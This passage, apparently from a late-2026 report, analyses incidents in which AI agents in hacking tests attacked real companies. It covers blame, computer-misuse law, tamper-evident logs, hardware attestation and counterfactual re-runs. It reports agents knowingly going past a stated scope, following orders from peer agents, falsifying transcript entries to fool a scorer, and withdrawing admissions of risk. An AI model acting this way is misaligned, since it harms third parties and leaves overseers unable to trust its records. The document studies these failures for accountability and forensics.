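Permission to use the internet for a task plausibly covers ordinary things, such as downloading a tool or reading a manual. Reading it as permission to impersonate people would be strange, and a tester should not need to forbid that explicitly. Even so, a one-sentence written prohibition would have settled the question.

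### Agents that had a written limit

OpenAI's agents had clearer instructions than any of the Claude models. Each ExploitGym task named a vulnerability, and METR found that the instructions made clear that the agent should use only that vulnerability and would fail if it used another approach. The agents understood this. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra", meaning Hugging Face's infrastructure. Another acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope but reasoned that it should continue because its task was impossible and its peers were taking part. METR found one agent that refused to join because the activity was malicious.

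The test's design still contributed a great deal. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its targets cannot be exploited through the named vulnerability. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 tasks, 22% of the total, made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. The relative chance that an unsolved task came up there is

(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

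An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to appear on the board as one that some model had solved. Impossible tasks seem to have been a large part of why so many agents looked for another way, though they didn't oblige any agent to attack anyone.

Training had also rewarded this kind of search. In one training task, an agent had to set a particular time for a social media post, but the interface had no setting for it. The agent found that its browser had full control of the machine, used that to change the time, and earned a reward. OpenAI's review found that such probing became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. Nobody had asked the model to attack another company, but training had repeatedly rewarded it for going around obstacles. OpenAI is therefore more responsible for the behavior, but that doesn't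 mean the behavior was permitted.

The agents had also worked out how to compute the flags directly, but they believed a scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them for doing so. They attacked Hugging Face largely to learn about this scorer so that they could get past it. OpenAI ran no such scorer, so the agents could have submitted the computed flags and passed.

### Orders from other agents

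Once agents reached the message board, much of their direction came from one another. One coordinating agent sent roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work traceable to it. METR used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, and about a quarter mentioned an assignment or a division of labor. METR suggests that agents may have taken these messages for instructions. An OpenAI researcher pointed out that the company had trained its agents to collaborate in some settings.

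The agents developed their own rules about permission. One considered writing to a dataset's owner from a hijacked email account and asked the board for consent. Another vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first agent obeyed. On July 13, after one agent had accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their orders cryptographically. At least 19 posted keys that day, and they sent 429 signed messages.

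The signatures added no permission, because none of the agents had the right to permit an attack on Hugging Face. To the agent receiving it, an order from a peer somewhat resembles prompt injection, because it comes from neither the operator nor the task, but here no one outside the group had planted the idea. An investigator who read only one agent's transcript might conclude that the agent had followed instructions, and would have to trace the assignments back through the board to find that they began with another agent.

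### The alert of June 27

OpenAI had an early chance to notice that a test was going beyond its limits. According to OpenAI, when responders traced the June 27 scanning to an ExploitGym run, they found the run using Artifactory as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The on-call staff still let it continue. Agents had obtained administrator credentials for Artifactory the day before, and they used them to run commands on the server until July 4.

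When an alert is traced to a test, people can easily take that as an all-clear, even if the agents have gone beyond what the test allows. The responders could tolerate activity only on OpenAI's own network, so their advice did not permit attacks on anybody else. No agent appears to have known about the advice.

The decision is better evidence of how careful OpenAI was than of what the agents were permitted to do. It is limited evidence even of OpenAI's care, because stopping the June run would not have been enough to prevent the attack on Hugging Face, which came from later runs that used a different flaw. Looking more closely at why agents were leaving each other messages might have been enough. OpenAI says the importance of the message board was not apparent to the leaders responsible for incident response, and concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response.

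### The cases side by side

| Case | Test approved? | Target's owner consented? | Act instructed? | Limits stated? | Signs of reality available to the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 version | Yes | No | Hacking, but not of this machine | No | Some; it briefly considered that the machines might be unrelated |
| Opus 4.7 | Yes | No | Unclear; the fictional target had nearly the same name | No | Strong; it wrote that the site was real |
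| Mythos 5, Anthropic's test | Yes | No | Unclear; the package may have been the intended solution | No | Strong; real domains and working public services |
| Internal research model | Yes | No | Hacking, but not of these machines | No | Mixed, then a real company's name |
| Meta's and Google's models | Yes | No | Hacking, but not of these companies | Unclear | Unclear |
| AISI's agents | Yes | No | No | Not for the internet | Strong; live sites and real people |
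| OpenAI's agents | Yes | No | No; one named vulnerability per task | Yes | Strong; agents wrote that the attack was out of scope |

The first two answers are the same in every row, so the dispute is about the other three. OpenAI's agents are the clearest example of the model's own initiative, because they had a limit, understood it and went past it. The Opus 4.6 version is the best example of a failed test. But OpenAI's test was also badly designed, with impossible tasks and a shared server. More blame for the test does not have to mean less for the model, because a bad design can make a harmful step likely even though nobody permitted it.

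People who blame the test tend to give the missing filters too much weight. OpenAI says the safeguards it uses for customers would have flagged the agents' ordinary work on ExploitGym as unsafe. The company therefore had to switch them off to allow the approved hacking, and the agents could infer nothing from their absence about whether other hacking was acceptable. Their absence does affect the developer's duty of care, because a company that removes one barrier has more reason to check the others.

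Other parts of the setup clearly did affect behavior. In an evaluation built after the attack, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold under the harness and system prompt used in ChatGPT. Supporters of the first view can fairly say that the same model behaves well under better instructions. The reply is that a model is also at fault if it respects other people's property only when instructed to, and that some customers will forget to include that instruction.

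### Why a developer's approval cannot replace the owner's consent

Under computer-misuse law, the first question is whether the system's owner gave permission. Under Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990, access is unauthorized if the person seeking it has no right to control access to the data and no consent from somebody who does. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act also depends on whether access was "without authorization". Neither Anthropic nor Irregular could therefore permit an attack on the business whose name resembled the fictional target's, even by a contract between them.

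Owners of public platforms often consent to some actions but not others. GitHub invites strangers to propose changes to public projects, so AISI's agent did not need special permission to propose one, but the invitation did not cover malicious code. GitHub confirmed to AISI that some of the agents' actions had violated its terms of service, although breaking a website's terms is not necessarily a crime.

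Guilt depends on the offender's state of mind as well as on lack of consent. The basic British offence requires the offender to know that the access is unauthorized, and the main US hacking offences require intent. A court cannot convict a model, so a prosecutor would have to prove what a person or company knew and intended. That would be difficult in Anthropic's cases, because Anthropic says neither it nor Irregular knew about the open connection.

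Schneier compared the Hugging Face attack with the Morris worm. In 1991 a federal appeals court upheld Robert Morris's conviction, ruling that prosecutors had to prove that he meant to access the computers without authorization but not that he meant to damage them. Intent to gain unauthorized access was the easiest part of the offence to prove against Morris, who had designed his worm to enter other people's machines. A prosecutor would struggle to prove it against OpenAI, which had designed a sandbox to keep its agents out of other people's computers.

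A developer's approval therefore matters mainly as evidence about the developer. In a criminal case, a signed scope that excluded the internet would help to show that nobody intended a break-in. In a civil negligence case, the same document could hurt the developer, because it would prove that the developer chose to run a hacking agent without filters and knew where the agent was not supposed to go. The court could then ask whether the developer took reasonable care to keep it out.

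### California's suit against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026. The state alleges that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported that month in "California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards". OpenAI has called the break-in a "warning shot".

OpenAI's technical report, published before the suit, outlines a possible answer. It attributes the models' behavior to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, models that persisted for a very long time, and messages from other agents. It adds that the agents exploited previously unknown vulnerabilities and that the models lacked the safeguards that protect customers. The last point helps reassure customers but does little to rebut a claim that the safeguards in OpenAI's tests were inadequate.

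Under AB 316, OpenAI can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, and its chronology contains evidence for and against that claim. On May 13 an agent in training used an exposed Hugging Face login to look for a file. On May 26 agents used exposed logins to create a repository on Hugging Face, and around that time an internal team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. On July 5 responders found that agents had taken administrator control of Artifactory, and hacking tests resumed two days later. In OpenAI's favor, it had by then blocked the routes it knew about, and there was no earlier case of more than a thousand agents organizing themselves through a package server.

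Courts usually ask whether a defendant could have foreseen the general kind of harm, not its exact course. After July 5, another escape attempt was easy to foresee. An attack on Hugging Face was easier to foresee for anyone who knew about the May logins, so the state's case may depend on when OpenAI's staff learned of them.

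## The view that records must be tamper-evident and machine-attested

Most of what outsiders know about the agents' reasoning in the Hugging Face attack comes from transcripts that OpenAI stored and later showed to METR. The agents had put false entries in some of those transcripts.

People who want tamper-evident records argue that the developer, the operator and the agent may each have something to hide, so an outsider should be able to check a record without trusting any of them. They propose linking log entries so that changes can be detected, storing copies with outsiders, recording the agent's actions from somewhere it can't reach, and having hardware certify which software ran. Most of these methods come from older work in computer security.

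### False and missing entries in OpenAI's transcripts

METR found clear evidence of falsified tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, or about 7%. At least 20% of the agents expressed interest in altering their records, and estimates based on looser criteria had been around half. The falsifications the team saw were all small tests and easy to spot. In one, a command appeared to return a different word from the one it should have printed. The team found no agent that had falsified many entries to hide something larger, but subtle falsification would be harder to find. The team's automated search also missed several known cases, so the true count is probably higher.

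As far as METR could tell, the agents were trying mainly to fool an automated scorer, not human investigators. They didn't seem to try to alter their recorded reasoning, which probably made the falsifications easier to find.

OpenAI's technical report is more reassuring, stating that none of the attempts the company observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. This can be consistent with METR's finding if those logs are different from the transcripts METR received. METR's count is safer to use for anyone relying on those transcripts.

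Most of the transcripts also lacked some activity, partly because the agents' computing environments sometimes reset. To estimate the loss, METR picked 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. It concluded that it had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. The transcripts gave only approximate start and end times for each run, so METR reconstructed the times of individual actions. It checked its method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.

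OpenAI copied the message board on July 20. By July 19, agents had gained administrator access to the system that ran it and could have edited or deleted messages. METR saw agents try this earlier but saw none succeed. It thought significant alteration was unlikely but could not rule it out, because it had no transcripts from July 19.

These faults only slightly weaken METR's main findings, which are based on hundreds of transcripts and the board itself. They would matter far more in a case with one agent, one transcript and an owner who wanted to mislead.

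### Chaining entries together

A hash chain makes later changes to a log visible. The hash stored with each entry covers both that entry and the previous hash:

*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *e*ᵢ)

Here *e*ᵢ is the entry, H is the hash function, ‖ joins two pieces of data end to end, and *h*₀ is a fixed starting value. In this invented log, server B belongs to another company.

| Entry | Content | Stored hash |
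|---|---|---|
| *e*₁ | Operator: "Test server A" | *h*₁ = H(*h*₀ ‖ *e*₁) |
| *e*₂ | Operator: "If that fails, get into server B" | *h*₂ = H(*h*₁ ‖ *e*₂) |
| *e*₃ | Agent logs in to server B | *h*₃ = H(*h*₂ ‖ *e*₃) |
| *e*₄ | Agent downloads the customer list | *h*₄ = H(*h*₃ ‖ *e*₄) |

Suppose the operator deletes *e*₂, so that the attack on server B looks like the agent's own idea. Anyone who recomputes the chain now gets H(*h*₁ ‖ *e*₃) for the login, which does not match the stored *h*₃. The mismatch shows that somebody removed or changed an entry at that point, but not what the entry was.

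An operator who controls the whole log can get around this by recomputing the later hashes as *h*₃′ = H(*h*₁ ‖ *e*₃) and *h*₄′ = H(*h*₃′ ‖ *e*₄). The three-entry log then passes every check. Removing the last entry is easier because the remaining hashes are still valid. Only someone who already holds the original *h*₄ can detect either change. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design that moves an agent's permission checks and audit log to a separate machine, therefore lets operators copy the latest hash to storage that nobody can overwrite.

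A chain with an outside copy mainly helps distinguish operator misuse from the model's own initiative, because it can reveal that an operator later deleted an order or inserted a prohibition. It would not have exposed the false entries METR found, because they were already false when they entered the transcripts.

### Trees, witnesses and timestamps

Checking a chain means going through every entry, and an operator may not want to show an outsider every entry. A Merkle tree solves both problems by hashing the entries separately, then hashing the results in pairs until a single hash, the root, is left. For four entries:

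root = H( H(H(*e*₁) ‖ H(*e*₂)) ‖ H(H(*e*₃) ‖ H(*e*₄)) )

To prove that *e*₂ is in the log, the operator reveals *e*₂, the hash of *e*₁ and the combined hash of the other two. The outsider computes the root from these, without reading the other entries, and compares it with the published root. The number of hashes the operator must reveal grows with the logarithm of the log's length. For a log of 1.2 million entries, the number in METR's copy of the message board, about 21 hashes would be enough. A similar proof shows that today's longer log contains yesterday's log unchanged.

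The outsiders who keep the roots are called witnesses. If an operator shows the police one version of a log and the victim another, the roots will differ, and a witness can tell which version is the original. *NovaFabric* (2026), a system that seals records of agent runs, cites Certificate Transparency, which already uses such logs across the internet to track the certificates that identify websites. It also cites a method by Schneier and John Kelsey that protects the entries written before an intruder takes over the logging machine. That method would have suited the message board, which was at risk only once agents had administrator access.

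To date an entry, the operator sends its hash to a trusted timestamping service, which returns a signed statement containing the hash and the time. This proves that the entry existed by then, but the operator could have written it an hour earlier or invented it a minute before. If each new entry includes the service's latest statement, it also proves that the entry was written after that statement was issued. With stamps every minute, METR would have had little need to reconstruct when actions happened. Like the registry's date on Northfield's test record, a timestamp helps to distinguish a sanctioned test from misuse. It can also show whether an order came before the act it is supposed to explain.

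All of these methods need someone outside the operator's control. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026), which proposes storing hashes on a blockchain, acknowledges that an append-only log run by the operator still requires trusting the operator.

### Why a sealed log cannot show that nobody gave an order

An investigator may need only one authentic order to prove misuse, but proving that the model acted on its own initiative is harder because it requires showing that no order existed. The log must therefore be complete as well as unaltered, but the methods above protect only recorded entries.

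Zhao (2026) proves this in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*. Suppose a company claims that every action of a certain kind had approval, and offers its own log as evidence. The claim may be true, or the agent may also have taken an unapproved action that the company left out. The log is identical in both cases, so any rule based only on the log must give the same verdict in both, and a rule that accepts the claim would be wrong in the second. Signatures and hash chains don't help, because omitting the action leaves the other entries unchanged. The same reasoning applies to a company's claim that nobody told its agent to attack.

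Zhao illustrates the problem with a hypothetical firm whose agent sends email. The firm's signed and chained log lists three messages with attachments and passes every check. The mail gateway, which other staff run, recorded four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth by an unlogged route, the log may have dropped it, or a person may have used the same account. The gateway's record proves that the message went out but doesn't show whether the agent or a person sent it. Zhao wants the gateway to record which program sent each message.

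Log entries can go missing by accident. OpenAI has reported a fault that left some customers' audit logs incomplete. The missing entries included changes to users, projects and API keys, the credentials programs use to call its models. The company has since added monitoring for sudden drops in the number of events. An investigator who found such a gap would not know at first whether a bug or a cover-up had caused it.

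### A second record outside the harness

In many systems, only the harness writes the transcript. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined sixteen agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework. They then tested what a second writer would add.

They first made a harness falsify its own record in 28 runs. It omitted a reply from the model in 14 runs and added a sentence the model had never produced in the other 14. The harness's hash chain passed inspection all 28 times, as expected from Zhao's proof.

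Their second writer is a separate process that keeps a ledger in two parts. One records everything that passes between the harness and the model, and the other records which programs start and which files change on the agent's machine. Anything in the ledger that is missing from the transcript is an omission, and anything found only in the transcript is an invention or alteration. Comparing the ledger with the transcript exposed all 28 falsehoods.

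A stricter trial used 84 new runs on a model from another company, with the rules for comparison fixed beforehand. The method found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on the 84 unaltered records. It also found that SWE-agent, a widely used harness, had silently omitted tool calls from 19 of its 28 records, with no interference from the researchers.

Careful reading is a poor substitute for tamper-evident records. A panel of human readers flagged 37% of altered records as altered, along with 10% of genuine ones. The AI reader that best distinguished the two flagged 49% of altered records and 5% of genuine ones.

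The researchers also tested a harness that falsified the model's input as well as the transcript, changing a failed software test into a passed one before the model saw the result. The false result then entered the part of the ledger that records model traffic. The other part had recorded the test program's exit code, which revealed the change in all 11 runs where a test had failed. This is the closest anyone has come to testing the kind of falsification METR found, although here the harness, not the agent, falsified the result.

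If an operator deletes an order from the transcript, the order will still be in a second record, the ledger, which can then help separate misuse from the model's initiative. However, Dai and colleagues did not check prompts this way. The harness writes the prompts itself, and nobody outside sees where the words came from. The ledger can show that the model received an order, but not that a person typed it.

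The operator could also rewrite the ledger. To check for this, Dai and colleagues fetched the model vendor's stored copies of all 708 calls from the 84 runs, and every copy matched the ledger. A vendor's copies are good evidence when the operator is an ordinary customer. In the Hugging Face case, however, OpenAI was both vendor and operator, so an investigator would have needed confirmation from another party.

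The test runs lasted at most seven minutes, and the only way out of the sandbox was through the recording process. OpenAI's agents worked for days, escaped their sandbox and took over a server. A recorder has to withstand that kind of attack before its records can be trusted as evidence of what such agents did.

### Proving which software ran

A log can describe a model faithfully and still describe the wrong one. An operator might declare a well-behaved commercial model and run a modified copy. Remote attestation addresses this by having hardware sign a statement about the software. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, describe the procedure:

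1. The hardware loads a program into an isolated area, called a trusted execution environment, and computes a hash of it. This hash is the measurement.
2. The program receives an input, produces an output and hashes the two together.
3. The hardware signs both hashes with a key that the operator cannot extract.
4. A checker verifies the signature, compares the measurement with a hash of the published program, and compares the other hash with the input and output in hand.

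The checker can also send a fresh random number for the hardware to include in the signed statement. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (Sokolov, 2026) uses this number to prevent an operator from reusing an old statement after changing the software.

Jin and colleagues applied the procedure to an OpenClaw agent with a safety filter, running on Amazon's cloud. They simulated three kinds of cheating (changing the filter, the signed statement or the agent's response), and the checks caught every attempt.

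In the signed statement, the hardware certified the program that called GPT-5.1 but not the model itself, which ran on an outside service. The statement also didn't cover the developer's own agent, including its private instructions, because the agent entered the isolated area after the measurement. A developer could therefore have told the agent to steal data and still obtained a valid signature showing that the filter had run.

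Certifying the model requires a measurement of its weights, the numbers that training produces. Sokolov tried this on a small scale, using a simulated security chip and a stand-in for the weights. The checks accepted a correct setup, flagged a changed model, and rejected a reused statement and a forged record of the agent's action. The method has yet to be shown to work with a real model on real hardware, but the parts exist. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a setup in which the main processor and the graphics chips, which do most of a large model's computing, each supply a signed report.

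Attestation is most useful for checking a claim that the actions were a test, because it shows whether the model and harness that ran were the ones declared in advance. It can also expose an operator who secretly modified a model and then blamed the standard model's own initiative. It does not distinguish a test from a theft carried out with the same software.

Attackers can also compromise the hardware. *TEE Anchor* (2026) discusses two attacks from 2025, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, that extracted secrets from trusted execution environments. Both required somebody to install a device inside the machine, so a guarded data center is much safer than a server in the suspect's office. Sokolov accepts that attestation still requires trust, but moves it to the hardware's maker and the checker.

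### HANSARD, a complete design

*HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026) combines most of these methods into one architecture for multi-agent systems. It assumes that the suspects produce the record. An agent may act with a later investigation in mind, and whoever runs the logs may be helping the agent.

Under HANSARD, a company deploying agents publishes a signed "readiness profile" before they do anything. The profile lists the channels the company will record, the channels it knows it can't record and how long it will keep the data. If evidence is missing later, a court can tell whether the company lost it or had never promised to collect it.

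Recorders sit at five points: calls to the model, tool calls, messages between agents, changes to an agent's memory, and task handoffs between agents. The recorders are not agents, and they keep their signing keys in trusted hardware. Each recorder numbers and chains its entries and continuously publishes roots to an outside log. If entry 44 arrives directly after entry 42, the system immediately raises an alarm. An omission therefore leaves a visible gap, which an ordinary hash chain would not guarantee.

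A dishonest recorder could still keep false records that agree with each other within one company. HANSARD proposes that several organizations, such as the model's vendor and the tool's provider, keep separate logs. Each organization would publish its log's roots and disclose the contents only under legal process. A false entry in one log should then conflict with another organization's log.

The most original part concerns blame. Sardianos and colleagues worry about "attribution laundering", in which many interchangeable agents share a harmful act so that removing any one of them would have changed nothing. They propose to detect it by replaying the incident without certain agents. Let *v*(S) be the fall in the probability of harm when the replay leaves out a set of agents S, and let A be all the agents. The measure is

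ρ = [ *v*(A) − Σ *v*({*a*}) ] / *v*(A)

where the sum runs over each agent *a* on its own. Suppose any one of three agents would have stolen a file if the others had not. Leaving out one agent changes nothing, while leaving out all three prevents the theft, so ρ = (1 − 0) / 1 = 1. If each agent had instead performed an essential step, leaving out any one would prevent the theft and ρ would be (1 − 3) / 1 = −2. A value near one means that the group caused the harm although no single member was necessary. With some 700 agents in the Hugging Face attack, most were probably replaceable, and a measure like this would keep that from looking like innocence.

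HANSARD grades each finding by the evidence behind it.

| Grade | Evidence | Strongest conclusion allowed |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | A plausible story drawn from the record | A hypothesis |
| E1 | A sealed record from one witness, with proof that it is unaltered and complete | A description of what the record contains |
| E2 | E1, plus replays that test causes | A claim about what caused the harm |
| E3 | E2, plus independent witnesses in other organizations | A claim that names the person or organization behind the agents |

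A finding can be graded above E0 only if sealed recording was in place before the incident. Such recording makes E2 possible, but E3 also requires standing arrangements with other organizations. Records of who delegated a task to whom are the most directly relevant to misuse, since they are meant to trace an agent back to a person.

The grades usefully discourage naming a culprit from a single log, but they are too strict. In July 2026 nobody had sealed the relevant records, so under the grades the identification of OpenAI would have remained a hypothesis, even though the two companies' separately kept evidence matched and OpenAI confirmed the identification.

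HANSARD is also only a design. Sardianos and colleagues report no tests, have not calibrated ρ and do not know whether the recording would be affordable at full scale. They acknowledge that a recorder captures only what passes through it. OpenAI's agents wrote many of their messages as folder names on a package server, which no one would have listed as a channel between agents. HANSARD's tool-call recorder might have captured the commands that created the folders, but its message recorder would have had nothing to record.

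### Other designs from 2026

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) says an auditor should be able to establish what happened, in what context, whether it broke a rule, who was responsible and whether the evidence is trustworthy. Unlike HANSARD, the paper includes measurements. Its evidence of what a practical recorder can do comes from Aegis, a program that sits between an agent and its tools. Aegis checks each tool call against rules before the call runs, then writes a signed and chained record of the decision. It stopped all 48 attacks in a prepared collection and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls.

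Its records identify the immediate source of a call and the session, but not the full chain of people and agents behind it, which is a serious gap when the question is who gave the orders. Nian and colleagues also rank logs by how well they resist alteration, with signed records at the top. Zhao, who worked on both papers, later distinguished resistance to alteration from completeness. A signed log can rank highest for resistance to alteration and still omit the entry that matters. Sardianos and colleagues make the related criticism that earlier work of this kind depends on trusting whoever captures the record.

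*AI Identity* (2026) focuses on handovers between companies. When one company's agent hands a task to another's, both companies should keep matching records of the handover. An operator that wanted to hide an order could then edit its own copy but not the other company's. HANSARD cites the same work for the finding that no identity standard in production use traces an agent's authority back to a person.

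### False entries and missing motives

Critics of this approach object that making a log tamper-evident does not make its entries true. A hash chain would have preserved the error about internet access in Anthropic's prompts. A thief who types "authorized red team" can have the phrase signed, timestamped and lodged with ten witnesses, but those records would show only that the phrase was in the prompt at a given time, not whether a client had hired him.

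Attestation has a similar weakness, since it shows what software ran but not who wanted it to run or why. The suspected Chinese group that used Claude Code for espionage could have produced the same signed statement about its software as an honest tester. A signature may also fail to identify who is operating the agent, because an intruder like the one in the OALABS case could copy the signing key along with the agent.

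Most proponents concede this. Sokolov writes that a perfect attestation reveals nothing about whether an action was authorized. In Zhao's email example, even a full set of records can't establish what the person who clicked "confirm" understood or intended.

Proponents reply that investigators infer intentions from what people wrote and did, which works only if the writing is genuine. A sealed order to break into server B is strong evidence of misuse, even if investigators have no theory of what the operator was thinking. A lie in a sealed record is also useful, because the liar can't revise it when new facts come out. A second record can also expose some entries that were false from the start, as the test with the lying harness showed.

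This reply works well for misuse, where the evidence is something a person wrote, but less well when the model acted on its own initiative. A complete and accurate record might establish that nobody ordered a break-in, but the investigator would still not know whether the model had misread its task, believed it was in a simulation or knowingly ignored a limit.

### Privacy and cost

Simple recording need not add much delay or storage. Aegis added a median of 8.3 milliseconds to each tool call, which is negligible compared with the seconds a model takes to answer. The ledger in the trial by Dai and colleagues could have been only slightly larger than the transcripts it checked, but it took up 2.78 times as much space because it stored repeated copies of some files.

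Trusted hardware is slower and more expensive. In Jin and colleagues' experiment, the filters and the agent's responses took 25% to 38% longer. The server cost 19.2 cents an hour instead of about one cent, or 18.5 times as much, mainly because the isolated area needed a machine with more memory. That ratio indicates little about the cost to a large developer, whose machines already have plenty of memory.

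Privacy is the harder problem. A complete record of an agent's work includes customers' letters, passwords and whatever else the agent read. The witnesses need only hashes, but the operator still has to store the contents. Zhao suggests that a second record contain only the fields needed to settle the claim, such as an email's recipient and a hash of its attachment.

Operators can also delete a record's contents and keep its hash. aiAuthZ stores the sensitive parts of each entry separately and erases them after a set time, and the chain still passes its checks. HANSARD would keep hashes for years and contents for a shorter time. The European Union's AI Act requires the logs of high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months. Sardianos and colleagues consider this short because intrusions can go unnoticed for a long time and lawsuits are slow.

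A hash can confirm what a prompt said only if someone has kept a copy of the prompt. If the operator erased the contents on schedule and no copy survives, an investigator might be able to prove that someone sent the agent 212 characters at 3:05 in the morning without knowing whether they were an order to attack or a question about disk space.

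## The view that the model itself must be re-run and examined

A complete and sealed log of Claude Mythos 5's run in Anthropic's misconfigured test would contain 234 actions for which the model's reasoning described its surroundings as simulated. The log would not show whether this belief led the model to attack real systems, or whether the model was going to attack them anyway and called them simulated to justify it.

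In July 2026 Anthropic accepted Claude's reasoning and wrote that Claude had mistaken the real systems for parts of the exercise. This was a large part of its case for blaming operations more than the model. In September Anthropic admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed when its only evidence was what Claude said it believed. It now faulted the models for biased reasoning (reading the evidence selectively to justify carrying on) and recklessness (a readiness to keep pursuing a task even when that could do harm).

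The transcripts were the same in both months, but in between, Anthropic had read them more thoroughly and run experiments on the models that produced them. People who favor such experiments argue that a transcript shows everything that came before an action but not which parts contributed to it. An attack may follow a false statement about internet access, hundreds of failed attempts and a company with a familiar name. To find out which of these contributed, someone has to change one and run the model again.

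Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, make this argument for agent failures in general. They argue that a claim that an agent acted because of something in its history should rest on a re-run in which only that thing changes, or on an estimation method checked against such re-runs. One of their examples shows how a tally of finished transcripts can mislead. In a collection of attacks on agents, 85% of the successful ones arrived through the responses of outside services, but the benchmark's designers had put the attack there in 85% of the tasks that the researchers could label. The tally is therefore not evidence of a particular weakness in how agents handle services.

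### Four ways of questioning a model

Anthropic's simplest method was to read the chain of thought alongside the actions, but a chain of thought does not include everything that influences a model. Sardianos and colleagues distrust such reasoning, so their HANSARD design stores it but never counts it as evidence of a cause.

Researchers can also question the model by cutting the transcript short, inserting a message from a human as if somebody had interrupted the test, and collecting the model's replies. The answers depend heavily on the wording of the question. "What's going on?" often produced a different account from "Are you connected to the real internet?"

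Interpretability tools examine activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. One of Anthropic's tools, a natural language autoencoder, turns activations into a paragraph of English. Another, the template lens, measures how closely an activation resembles the ones that usually come before a given word. The autoencoder's output is sometimes false, and the lens only scores single words, so Anthropic takes their results seriously mainly when they agree.

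In resampling, researchers re-run the model from a chosen point, usually after editing what it has just seen, and count how often it still takes the harmful step. When the re-run lasts several turns, a second model simulates the results of the agent's commands so the agent cannot attack anybody. The edits and simulated results never quite match the original environment. The re-run also starts with the model's earlier misbehavior in its context, which may encourage more.

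Anthropic trusts the model's reasoning and answers most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. This ranking is odd, since the company had just retracted a conclusion drawn from a model's own statements. Resampling is harder to do well, but it is the only one of Anthropic's methods that directly tests a cause.

### Measuring the effect of an edit

A model chooses its words partly at random, so a single re-run proves very little. Researchers make many and compare the rates:

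effect of the edit = action rate with the edit − action rate without it

Suppose an agent attacks a server in 70 of 100 unedited re-runs. Researchers then add a line stating that the server belongs to a stranger, and the agent attacks in 50 of 100. (These numbers are invented.) The effect is −20 percentage points, and its standard error is

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 100 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 100) ≈ 0.068

The 95% interval runs from −33 to −7 points, about two standard errors on either side of the estimate. The line very probably reduced the attacks, but the size of the reduction is uncertain. With 100 runs per condition and attack rates near 50%, chance alone can produce a difference of up to about 14 points, so an edit reported to have "had no effect" may have had a moderate one. Halving the standard error takes four times as many runs.

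The formula accounts only for random variation between re-runs, not for the choice of restart point or the wording of the edit. Ten thousand re-runs from one moment in one transcript would give a very precise answer, but only about that moment.

### What moved Mythos 5 and what did not

Anthropic first tested whether Mythos 5 could recognize the real internet at all. It showed each tool output from the incident, without the surrounding transcript, to a separate copy of the model and asked whether it came from a real system. The copies judged 79% of the outputs real. During the incident, the model's reasoning had clearly labeled incoming evidence as real in three places, or about 1% of its actions. The reasoning described the evidence as part of the simulation for 72% of actions and did not address whether it was real for the rest.

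Two differences weaken the comparison as evidence against the model. The copies were answering a direct question, while the model in the incident had to raise the matter itself. The copies also had not read the prompt that falsely ruled out internet access, and a model that had read it could reasonably give it some weight. But if that false statement explained the attack, good evidence against it should have reduced the attacks.

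Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5's professed belief that it was in a simulation explained its actions. Researchers re-ran the model from two points: while it was still exploring the network, and just before it committed itself to publishing the malicious package. They altered the preceding output to make the environment look more real or more fake, such as by adding details of genuine or false security certificates. Just before the commitment, making the environment look more real raised the share of re-runs in which the model wrote that its target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it went on to act outside the sandbox in about 45% of re-runs whichever version it saw. From the earlier point, it did so in roughly 74% to 89% of re-runs, depending on the version. This is the inquiry's best evidence that the model's professed belief was not why it continued.

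One edit did work. When researchers added a line stating that the host was live on the public internet and was not a replica built for the exercise, Mythos 5 never uploaded the package by the original route, although in 22% of re-runs it looked for a simulated way to do it. This is less reassuring than it seems, because real servers do not come with such a statement, and an agent that needs one will seldom get it in time.

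Anthropic inserted a message stating that only the systems named in the task were in scope. This also worked, but its effect faded.

| Turns between the reminder and the action | Re-runs in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| None | 90% |
| One | 55% |
| Two | 45% |
| Three | 40% |
| No reminder given | 0% |

Anthropic suspects a kind of momentum, in which a model's recent activity outweighs an instruction. A limit at the top of the prompt might have had less effect than one would hope over a run of almost 1,900 actions, though Anthropic did not test that placement here.

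### Why a model's admissions are poor confessions

An investigator who questioned Mythos 5 would have got different answers depending on when they asked. Soon after it settled on the malicious package, it acknowledged in almost 90% of its answers that its actions might affect real systems. By action 250 the share had fallen to about 15%, and it was close to zero when the package went online. After a compaction, which replaces the model's earlier work with a summary to save space, the share jumped to about 40%, although the model's access to the real internet had not changed.

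Mythos 5 also acknowledged possible harm more often when the question was described as a private note that its operators would not read, doing so in 27% of its answers compared with 13% for the ordinary question. Anthropic thinks this hints that the model suppresses its concerns when talking to people, but calls the effect small. When researchers asked the model why it was continuing despite a risk it had admitted, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back in only 7%. At least one of two contradictory answers is not an honest report, but the contradiction does not show which.

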